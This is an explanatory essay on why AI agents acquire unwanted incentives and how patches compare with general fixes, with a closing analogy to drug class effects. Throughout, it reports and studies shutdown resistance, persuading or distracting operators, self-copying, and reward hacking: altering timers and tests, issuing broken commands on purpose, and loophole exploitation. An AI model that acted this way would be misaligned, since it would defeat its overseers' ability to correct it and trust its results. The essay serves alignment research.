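# Case-by-Case Patches and General Solutions for Unwanted AI Incentives

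## Unwanted incentives and the two ways to remove them

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. Its designers may have written the goal as a formula, or it may be a tendency the agent acquired in training. Either way, the goal gives the agent incentives, which are reasons to cause or prevent something because doing so serves the goal. Designers intend some of these incentives but don't foresee others. The best-known unintended incentive is to avoid being switched off. An agent can't finish a task while it is off, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on.

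Developers can either block the particular behaviour they have noticed or change whatever made it worthwhile, which may remove a whole family of behaviours at once. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws this contrast for machines that resist correction. Researchers can analyse such behaviours case by case, but the work might become much simpler if some general solution kept the pressure to resist from arising.

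### Where the incentives come from

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Nobody programmed it to protect itself, but it can't win games while unplugged, so if it maximises expected wins it will try to prevent being unplugged. It will also resist a programmer who wants it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess, and it has a use for extra money, which buys chess books and tutors. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

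The usual name for the pattern is instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. He also warns that the aims are easier to predict than the actions, because an agent may find ways of pursuing them that do not occur to us. This makes it hard to list in advance every action that should be forbidden.

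Thorstad (2026) criticizes the thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he separates two claims in Bostrom's wording. The first is that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, and the second is that agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad says money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Tarsney (2025) makes a milder criticism in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He thinks there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing the agent's goals.

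Thorstad makes a strong objection to the forecast of catastrophe, but the weaker claim alone gives a designer reason to worry. If staying on helps an agent achieve its goal, the agent will resist shutdown unless some other consideration outweighs that benefit, and the designer has to make sure that one does.

Language-model agents sometimes behave as the argument suggests. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up access to a system. The agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the step its user needed in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers attribute the incentive to the objective rather than to a survival instinct, and one of their comparisons fits that explanation well. Agents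 told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

Those scenarios are designed to apply heavy pressure. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models more ordinary office work, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline, and found instrumental shortcuts in only 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of them. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers made the forbidden shortcut the only way to finish the task.

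Instrumental reasoning can rise and then fall as a model is trained towards a goal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked a small open model, OLMo-3, through its training. The share of test answers with instrumental reasoning rose from 25.0% after the first fine-tuning stage to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. The two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of answers on average, so the rise and fall are more reliable than the exact levels.

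### The incentive as a number

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if its operator shuts it down first. The operator will do so with probability 0.3. The agent can disable the switch, at a cost of 1 point. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

If the AI disables the switch, it finishes for certain and scores 10 − 1 = 9. That is 2 points more than if it leaves the switch alone, which gives it an incentive to disable the switch that nobody wrote into the goal. The incentive would disappear if disabling the switch took away more than 3 points, or if the chance of shutdown fell below one in ten.

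*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also measures an incentive as a difference in value between options. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human who may switch it off. The paper shows that if the human's choice is random and unrelated to the quality of the plan, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. The agent above is in that position because it is shut down at random, with a 30% chance.

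### Patches and general fixes

A patch is a change aimed at one specific behaviour or situation. Here the designer might subtract 5 points whenever the agent disables the switch. Disabling it would then be worth 4 points and leaving it alone would still be worth 7, so the agent would no longer have an incentive to disable it. The rest of the system would barely change.

The gap between 10 and 0 remains, though. If the agent can instead talk the operator out of pressing the switch, again giving up 1 point, it gets 9 and the 2-point incentive returns. Persuasion is then the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls difficulties of this sort patch-resistant, because most simple solutions only move them somewhere else.

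A general fix targets a cause that many unwanted behaviours share, including behaviours nobody has listed. Here that cause is the gap in points. Suppose the designer also gives the agent 10 points on shutdown, an approach researchers call utility indifference. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 points, and any manoeuvre that loses points along the way is worth less. This removes the incentive for persuasion even if the designer never considered it.

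Another candidate changes how shutdown affects the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot the aim of serving the human, make it uncertain whether its plan does so, and assume the human presses the switch only when the plan is bad. To adapt the example, suppose the task is worth 10 points with probability 0.7 and does 20 points of harm with probability 0.3, and the operator can tell which. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0, while leaving it alone is still worth 7. This fix depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator judges poorly and the agent is nearly certain of its goal, the incentive to bypass the human returns. Sometimes that is desirable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

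Fixes vary in how general they are. Rewarding an agent for shutdown removes its reasons to avoid shutdown but not its reasons to gather computing power. Arbital's list of pressures worth averting also includes the pressure to self-improve as fast as possible and the pressure to convince programmers that the system is aligned whether or not it is.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue against patching. They consider an agent with separate penalties for deception, blocking its shutdown button, building new agents without buttons, and so on. They argue that a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception, and that running such a search is dangerous even when it fails. They compare patching to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element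 that competes with the heating coil.

This seems right for an agent that can search widely, but much less compelling for one that cannot. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, notes that an emergency switch is often enough for limited systems such as self-driving cars, provided the car cannot damage the switch or stop people from using it. The problem becomes hard once an agent can create or take over new means of action, which Holtman says any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do.

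### Side effects and off-target effects

A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not require. If the disabled switch also controlled the machine next door, being unable to turn that machine off with the switch is a side effect. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, treat negative side effects as part of value specification, the problem of getting a system to work towards the right goals.

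An off-target effect is a change that an intervention causes in something it was not meant to change. Here the developer makes the intervention, and a fix for side effects can itself have off-target effects.

Rewarding an agent for being shut down creates an unwanted incentive if the designer sets the reward too low or too high. Call the reward s. Leaving the switch alone is worth 7 + 0.3s to the agent, and disabling it is worth 9. Suppose the agent can also provoke its own shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving until the operator reacts, and loses 1 point by doing so, which makes this option worth s − 1. The agent disables the switch if s is below about 6.7 and provokes shutdown if s is above about 11.4. At s = 15, for example, provoking shutdown is worth 14 and leaving the switch alone is worth only 11.5. The safe range is this wide only because manipulation loses the agent a point. As that loss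 shrinks to zero, the range narrows to exactly 10. Soares and colleagues prove one theorem for rewards that are too low and another for rewards that are too high. They regard the second case as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own switch might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

Holtman simulated a similar case in which an agent runs a car factory. The agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. It receives 1 for each electric car both before and after. The agent can divert a tenth of its output into lobbying over when the button is pressed, and it lobbies for delay even though its reward function includes nothing about politics. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the button press to 2, the agent stopped lobbying. At 2.5,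 it lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier.

In language models, the effects of training can spread further and be harder to foresee. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write insecure code and found scheming and sycophancy, behaviors unrelated to code. The experiment did not test a safety fix, so it only illustrates how much narrow training can affect other behavior.

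### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction and does not work to prevent, provoke or manipulate them. Soares and colleagues reduce this to the case of a single shutdown button and set five requirements for the agent's goal:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
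4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The original agent in the example breaks the second requirement, and an agent rewarded too much for shutting down breaks the third. The fourth matters because, as Everitt and colleagues explain, an agent may start copies of itself on other machines, and those copies may not receive the message when the original shuts down. Without the fifth, a machine that never did anything would meet the requirements. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five.

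Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third requirement from his version of the list because he does not assume that an agent heading for catastrophe should refrain from encouraging its shutdown. The danger of staged harm is a good reason to keep the requirement, although a designer would still want the agent to report a real fault.

### Four questions for comparing fixes

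Behaviour alone can mislead developers about what a fix covers, because agents may resist shutdown for different reasons. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, resistance in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, but resistance in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. A developer who measured only the total would have seen an improvement and might have missed that the fix left one cause untouched.

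Even the modest 5-point fine has a side effect, because an agent told to remove a faulty switch and install a new one now has a reason to delay the repair.

A patch that works alone can fail when combined with another. A single 10-point payment for shutdown removes the incentive to disable the switch without creating an incentive to provoke shutdown. But if two teams each add this payment without telling the other, shutdown is worth 20 points, waiting is worth 13, and provoking shutdown is worth 19, so the system has an incentive to provoke shutdown.

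Case-by-case repair suits failures that developers can notice in time and undo. Holtman warns that with a very capable agent, discovering a loophole "might not always be a survivable event". He therefore wants developers to make the initial goal as safe as they can, even when the agent is corrigible.

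## Why blocking one behaviour can produce a similar one

Penalising an agent for disabling its off switch fails if persuading the operator not to press it works just as well. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out the general argument. An agent chooses its highest-scoring option. When its designers forbid or penalise that option, it chooses the best one left. The patch doesn't change what made the first option score well, and similar options usually score well for the same reason, so the replacement is often similar to the original.

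Let A be the set of options the agent can think of and U(a) the score of option a. The unpatched agent picks the a in A that maximises U(a). If a patch forbids a region B, the agent maximises U over A \ B, the options in A that are not in B. When similar options have similar scores, the new maximum tends to lie just outside B. A penalty replaces U(a) with U(a) − P(a), where P is positive inside B and zero elsewhere. Once the penalty makes every option in B worse than the best option outside it, increasing the penalty doesn't change the agent's choice.

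The set A also grows as the agent becomes more capable. In an Arbital thought experiment, an AI whose goal is human happiness tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until extra computing power lets it consider giving people heroin. Its programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it turns to cocaine, then a new drug that nobody has listed, then paying humans to administer heroin, then an advertising campaign. After one more patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then nobody can edit its goal against its will. Good behaviour after a patch may mean only that the agent hasn't yet thought of an option that scores higher.

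### How many options the designer has to find

In the switch example, the 5-point fine lowers disabling the switch from 9 points to 4, below the 7 for leaving it alone. But if the agent can distract the operator until the task is done, at a cost of 1.5 points, it scores 8.5. Any manoeuvre that reliably prevents shutdown at a cost of c points is worth 10 − c, which beats 7 whenever c is below 3. Suppose the agent has six:

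| Way of preventing shutdown | Cost | Score without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 1 | 9 |
| Persuade the operator | 1 | 9 |
| Distract the operator | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Finish the task from a copy on another machine | 2 | 8 |
| Lock the control room | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Build a backup power supply | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The designer has to find and penalise the first five ways of avoiding shutdown before allowing shutdown, which scores 7, becomes the agent's best option. After four patches, the agent gains only half a point by avoiding shutdown, down from 2, but it still does so every time, so the operator gets no benefit until the fifth patch. If the designer has a 90% chance of spotting each option, independently of the others, the chance of spotting all five is about 59%. With 20 options, the chance of spotting them all is about 12%.

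The list also includes manoeuvres that only sometimes work. Reducing the chance of shutdown from 0.3 to p is worthwhile if it means giving up less than 3 − 10p points, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 points to halve the risk.

### Patch resistance

Arbital traces most alleged cases of patch resistance to one of two sources. One is a convergent instrumental strategy, such as avoiding shutdown. For example, designers might write a shutdown function, which the AI deletes. If they then subtract a million points for deleting or obstructing the function, the AI writes another function that restarts the AI after shutdown. If they also penalise running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate system to continue its work while it is off.

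The other reason a similar behaviour can appear is that what people want is complex. For example, when designers use smiles to measure happiness, the AI proposes pinning people's lips into a smile. When they change the target to the brain states that normally produce smiles, it proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce opiates. Each correction removes only one difference between the simple goal and the intended one.

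These two cases need different fixes. Utility indifference removes the shared cause of the shutdown failures. The happiness failures have no single cause to remove, so the designer needs some way to convey a lot of information about human values.

Arbital uses the term "patch-resistant" to warn against simple solutions, and adds that calling a problem this "is not to assert that it is unsolvable". In its encouraging historical example, early AI researchers who worked in formal logic needed separate rules to state that a ringing alarm suggests a burglar, that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and that an alarm during an earthquake doesn't suggest a burglar. The special cases kept multiplying. A causal model handles all of them with one description of what causes what.

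In the comments on Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the argument. He thinks a system that maximises a goal minus ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he expects sensible developers to build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. The article's author replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway.

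### Eurisko and the naval wargame

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a national wargame tournament with a fleet that his program Eurisko had designed. Players had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on futuristic warships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat reports in *Nature of Heuristics III* that most rivals brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary enemies could not hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs.

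For 1982, the organisers banned repairs and changed other rules, such as slowing down a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships at the rear. Eurisko won again. Lenat writes that the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new loophole was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat says the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. They then said they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time.

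This is a good example of patches failing, but a poor one of the *nearest* unblocked strategy. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the 1981 fleet. The new design owed more to a general rule of thumb Eurisko had learned, to choose designs close to an extreme but not quite at it. An organiser watching for variants of the 1981 fleet would have missed it. Lenat also guided the search by weeding out bad rules each morning, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win.

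### Exploits in trained language models

The argument also applies to language models, even though nobody writes their goals as formulas. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so a model can still learn ways round a rule. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans that score well under simulated regulations. They based some of these regulations on real rules but left out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a prohibition to the model's instructions, and plans that broke a prohibition earned no reward. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the number of loopholes the model found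 ranged from 12 in basketball's salary cap to 65 in airline ticketing. Later plans often kept the same trick but complied with the wording of the prohibitions, many of which described how an exploit looked instead of how it worked.

The patches had some effect. In four of the five environments, scores peaked early and then declined, and in four the pass rate had fallen to zero by the last round. Larger penalties had less effect. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. This fits the formula, because a larger penalty doesn't affect a plan that never triggers it. The experiment used language models to simulate the outcomes and judge the loopholes, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often real regulations would fail.

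A single training setup can allow several similar exploits. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), developers rewarded a model for writing fast programs for graphics chips, but their timer measured only the work in the chip's main queue. Of 250 programs, 82 moved work to other queues, which produced a false 18-fold speedup overall. The developers made the timer wait for every queue. They also found programs that postponed the calculation until after the timer stopped, shrank the problem, or reused old answers. All of these exploits appeared during early training, so there is no evidence that patching one led to another.

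The same kinds of tricks were still common in 2026. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Among the exploits, 259 programs used less precise arithmetic, 134 altered the timing functions and 100 hid work on other queues. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a more general remedy, timing the whole job from a separate process. The measured time then includes work on any queue or thread, and the program can't reach the timer.

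In two other projects, one exploit did follow another. In *Kevin* (2025), a small model copied the reference answer instead of writing its own program. The developers switched to a more capable model, which could more often earn reward without cheating. The new model wrote its own code for the easy operations but used the existing library for the hard ones, so the developers gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions.

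*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant that deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded examples with broken commands from training. The developers then began counting those examples as failures. The assistant also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which the paper calls a "subtler version" of the problem, and the developers had to change the reward again. The paper doesn't say that the first fix caused the second exploit, but both behaviours let the assistant avoid penalties.

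Reducing one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour agreement over sound reasoning, may increase another, but the evidence is weak. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. Emotional reassurance fell from 47% of its errors to 18%, while hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64%. The test had only 45 questions, so those shares imply that reassurance fell from seven errors to two and hedged agreement rose from four to seven. Three extra errors are too few to be sure that some failures changed form.

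### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a system could learn from a series of patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner forbids those too. The robot could instead work out what the prohibitions have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hopes that enough examples would let a system infer restrictions nobody has listed, but he leaves open whether it would learn to manipulate people instead. It is similarly unclear how far a model trained against a blackmail test would apply the lesson beyond that test.

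In the switch example, penalties for disabling the switch, persuading the operator and distracting the operator fit at least two rules. "Do not reduce the chance of shutdown" also rules out finishing the task from a copy, while "do not interfere with the switch or the operator" allows it. An agent that still seeks the original points does better under the second rule, earning 8 rather than 7. The learner's existing goals therefore matter. Liu and colleagues' model had every prohibition in its instructions, but it earned reward by getting round them and had no incentive to learn their purpose.

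It seems more promising to have the system that assigns the reward learn from the patches. CUDA-L1's developers kept a database of known hacks. When a program's reward jumped, a second model was shown the three most similar past cases and checked the program for cheating. This should help most with hacks that closely resemble known ones and least with new kinds.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a signal that carried over much further. They compared a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether they described a shortcut, none of them about programming. The difference scored 97, where 50 is chance, at separating coding attempts that rewrote the tests from other attempts. Comparable signals for features such as wordiness scored 51 to 57. Wu and Tang then reduced the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores, which suppressed hacking more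 robustly than altering the model's activity as it wrote. They left the reward unchanged for below-average scores, so that the model would gain nothing by hiding the signal.

That is good evidence that a model can have a concept broader than the examples, although Wu and Tang chose the concept themselves and tested it on one kind of hack. According to Arbital, a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover everything people value. Armstrong's method therefore looks better suited to shutdown, where one short rule covers the whole family, than to happiness.

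### When patches are enough

Arbital's argument has three preconditions, and a patch may work if one of them is missing. The agent must be searching for ways to satisfy its goal, its options must be too complicated for designers to describe all the relevant ones, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent. Chess has too many positions for that, but its rules define a win exactly, so designers don't have to keep patching the definition of winning in a chess program.

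Some training environments are also simple enough to repair completely. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers built one from 103 coding problems with a known set of loopholes, such as ending the program before any test ran. They patched every loophole in a second version and used it to train a comparison group of models that did not hack.

A narrow fault that stays the same is also a good candidate for a local repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which generally need revising, from bugs in the environment, which usually need a local repair, though the boundary is fuzzy. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models found answers to coding tasks in version histories, old build files and duplicate folders. The developers removed these answers, so models couldn't copy them however hard they searched. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar cleaning, plus a second model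 that inspects passing submissions and gives zero reward to any it judges to be hacks. This inspection gives some protection against leaks the developers missed.

Patches also last longer when honest work is better rewarded. Wu and Tang let two small models edit the tests that graded their code. At first the models wrote replacement tests that their own solutions failed, so they went back to solving the problems. After about 25 training steps they returned to hacking, this time with tests that always passed. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. In the switch example, raising the value of leaving the switch alone from 7 to 9.5 would make it higher than the value of any manoeuvre in the table, without a separate rule against each one.

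Patches also hold better when the model is weak at searching for alternatives. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models and finds substantially more hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model that saw the growing list of prohibitions but received no further training found 43% of the known loopholes, against 61% for the trained model. But a weak agent can still repeat a mistake in a new form. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge instead. A patch that relies on weak search also needs retesting whenever the model improves because, according to Arbital, anything patched until it worked at one level of capability can be expected to break at a much higher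 one.

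## How to tell whether several failures share one cause

A general fix works only when the failures it targets have a common cause. If an agent disables its shutdown switch and persuades its operator to leave it running, both because shutdown would lose it 10 points, then removing that loss fixes both problems. But if the agent persuades the operator for another reason, such as winning approval, the persuasion will continue. Developers therefore need evidence about causes before they choose one general fix over several patches.

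Drug safety researchers face a similar problem when one drug harms patients and they have to judge whether related drugs will do the same. If all the drugs in a class share a benefit or harm, researchers call it a class effect. Drugs are only an analogy for AI, but they are a good place to start because the members of a class often act on the same known protein, and large trials have measured the effects of many of them.

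### Harm from the mechanism and harm from the molecule

Most drugs work by acting on a particular protein. If acting on that protein causes harm, every drug that does so is likely to cause the same harm. Anticoagulants, for example, tend to cause bleeding. Other harms come from a molecule's own properties, such as how the body breaks it down or which other proteins it affects, and a related drug may not cause them.

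Painkillers known as NSAIDs, such as ibuprofen, block the enzymes COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach, so companies developed drugs that mainly block COX-2. Researchers had reason to worry about the heart before there were any clinical results. According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, studies had shown that COX-2 in blood vessels produced prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, and that the COX-2 inhibitors rofecoxib and celecoxib reduced traces of it in urine. One trial then found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older NSAID, and another found more cardiovascular events with rofecoxib than with a placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

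Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, reviewed the evidence for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They linked all three approved COX-2 inhibitors to serious cardiovascular events but could not rank them by risk. Results differed between trials even for the same drug. In one trial, celecoxib multiplied the risk by 2.5 at the lower dose and 3.4 at the higher, while a nearly identical trial found a ratio of 1.1. Jenkins and Seligman still judged the data consistent with a class effect. They extended that judgment to the older NSAIDs, most of which had no long trials, and recommended a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, for every prescription NSAID. But they treated life-threatening skin reactions as a problem specific to valdecoxib, which caused them more often than other COX-2 inhibitors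 did, and recommended asking Pfizer to withdraw the drug.

Later evidence suggests that the risk tracks a drug's mechanism more closely than its official class. Bhala, Emberson and colleagues pooled 280 trials comparing an NSAID with a placebo in *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. COX-2 inhibitors raised the rate of major vascular events by 37%, and diclofenac, which is classed as a traditional NSAID, raised it by 41%. Naproxen showed no significant increase. According to *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications*, diclofenac is as selective for COX-2 as celecoxib is, which may explain why its risk is similar to that of the COX-2 inhibitors.

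Some of the harm may still be specific to rofecoxib. That review links rofecoxib's effects on the heart to its unusual metabolism. *Celecoxib exerts protective effects in the vascular endothelium* cites an analysis in which the difference in risk between COX-2 inhibitors and older NSAIDs disappeared when rofecoxib was excluded. Researchers also don't fully understand how COX-2 protects the heart, so the mechanism was a useful warning but couldn't be used to determine how much risk each drug would carry.

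Statins show the same mixture more clearly. They lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme in the liver, and *Rhabdomyolysis or Severe Acute Hepatitis* reports that they can all damage muscle, more so at higher doses. The severe form, rhabdomyolysis, is a breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure. Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch* describes a study of more than 250,000 patients that found 5.34 cases per 10,000 person-years with cerivastatin and 0.44 with three other statins, a twelvefold difference. Cerivastatin left the world market in 2001. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* reports that 12 of 31 deaths among cerivastatin users involved people who also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug.

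The whole class thus carries some risk of muscle damage, but most of cerivastatin's excess risk was specific to that drug. The source of that excess is harder to find. Pelletier, Wiegers and colleagues (2016), in *ToxEvaluator*, used software to list 44 proteins with some link to muscle disease that cerivastatin might act on. The list included the drug's intended target, and each entry was only a hypothesis, which researchers might test with laboratory panels for unintended targets.

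### A statistical test for class effects

Winnenburg, Sorbello and Bodenreider (2015), in *Exploring adverse drug events at the class level*, tried to detect class effects automatically from 189,800 medical articles about drug harms. For each drug and harm they calculated a reporting ratio:

reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of articles that mention both the drug and the harm, and b is the number that mention the drug but not the harm. The numbers c and d are the same counts for articles that don't mention the drug. If 20% of the articles on one drug report muscle damage, compared with 2% of the other articles, the ratio is 10.

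Winnenburg and colleagues then took the logarithm of each ratio and used a clustering program to divide the drugs in a class into two groups, each with similar values. They compared the two group means with Welch's t-test, which allows one group to vary more than the other. If the means differed significantly, some drugs contributed more to the harm than others. If the means did not differ significantly, or if the program found only one group, they concluded there was a class effect.

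The method could test only 488 of 794,223 combinations of drug class and harm, because in most combinations at least one drug had no reports of the harm. The program found a single group in 31 of the 488 and two groups in the other 457. The means of the two groups differed significantly in 120 cases and did not in 337. Those 337 cases and the 31 with a single group counted as class effects, about three quarters of the combinations tested.

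The test found no significant difference between statins in reports of rhabdomyolysis, and every statin had such reports. SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, did differ in reports of long QT syndrome, a disturbance of heart rhythm. Citalopram and escitalopram had reporting ratios of about 20, while sertraline and paroxetine had ratios between 1 and 2. The similarity between the first two makes chemical sense, since escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up citalopram. The same method found that SSRIs share another harm, sexual dysfunction. Researchers therefore have to check each harm separately, because a class can have a common cause for one harm and not for another.

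### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

A test can miss a real difference when it has little data. For SSRIs and sexual dysfunction, the program put fluoxetine and fluvoxamine in one group and four other drugs in the other. The average reporting ratio was about 50% higher in the pair, but the p-value was 0.28, so Winnenburg and colleagues concluded that there was a class effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same six figures runs from about one fifth to about eleven times the other group's average, so the data can't rule out a large difference in either direction.

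The clustering step creates the opposite problem. It forms groups that are as different as possible, so an ordinary t-test will sometimes find a significant difference where none exists. Even a real difference doesn't necessarily rule out a class effect. In one group of aminoglycoside antibiotics, the reporting ratio for inner-ear disease averaged 57 for seven drugs and more than 350 for two. Winnenburg and colleagues sensibly regard both averages as high enough to call ear damage a class effect.

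Statins are the most instructive case. The test found no significant difference between its groups, even though the class includes cerivastatin. This result supports the claim that all statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, but their risks differ greatly. The test can miss such differences because it uses reporting ratios, which measure how often articles mention a harm, not how often patients suffer it.

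Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) use a stricter rule in *Ontology-based systematical representation and drug class effect analysis*. They count a harm as a class effect only if it is listed for every drug in the class. This avoids treating a lack of evidence as proof, but one missing entry can hide a real class effect. Common complaints can also be listed for every drug in many unrelated classes, so Wang and colleagues also test whether the harm is more common in one class than in the rest.

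A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. If a doubling of risk would matter, the whole confidence interval for the risk ratio between two drugs should lie between one half and two. Evidence of a shared mechanism strengthens the conclusion because it gives a reason to expect the same harm from untested drugs.

### The cost of each mistake

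Regulators often have to decide before they have such evidence. On 9 November 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, may carry a risk of NAION, a rare condition that causes sudden, painless and sometimes permanent loss of vision in one eye. It ordered that the risk be listed on 12 products, including Ozempic and Zepbound (Coffey, 2026, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*). Pharmacy Times (2026), in *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk*, reports that the analysis of clinical trials included only 15 probable cases and that animal data revealed no mechanism.

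The class-wide warning may put patients off GLP-1 drugs that would have helped them, if only some of the drugs carry the risk. But if they all carry it and the FDA had named only some, doctors might have switched patients from one risky drug to another, thinking it was safe. A label change is easier to make and reverse than a withdrawal, so a class-wide warning is reasonable even on thin evidence. Regulators do sometimes scale back warnings. In October 2026 the FDA removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings of three menopause patches, though EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* notes that the cardiovascular and breast cancer warnings remain elsewhere on the labels.

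Precautionary warnings also make class effects look better established than they are. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found boxed warnings on 626 drugs in 250 classes, and drugs in the same class often had similar warnings. These similarities are useful to doctors but aren't independent evidence of a shared cause. Nineteen drugs that block COX enzymes have boxed warnings partly because Jenkins and Seligman recommended one for the whole class when trials of most of those drugs were missing.

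Assuming a shared cause makes people in medicine more careful, because they become wary of related drugs, but it can make AI developers less careful. A developer who wrongly believes that one cause explains ten failures may fix that cause, test two of the failures and stop watching the other eight. Wrongly assuming separate causes wastes effort on patches and leaves unlisted behaviours unaddressed, but the developer still knows that each new behaviour needs checking.

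The analogy is also weaker at the start of an investigation. Chemists can isolate a drug's target and measure how strongly a molecule binds to it. Developers don't start out knowing which of an AI system's failures share a mechanism, so they first need a way to describe possible causes.

### Causal influence diagrams

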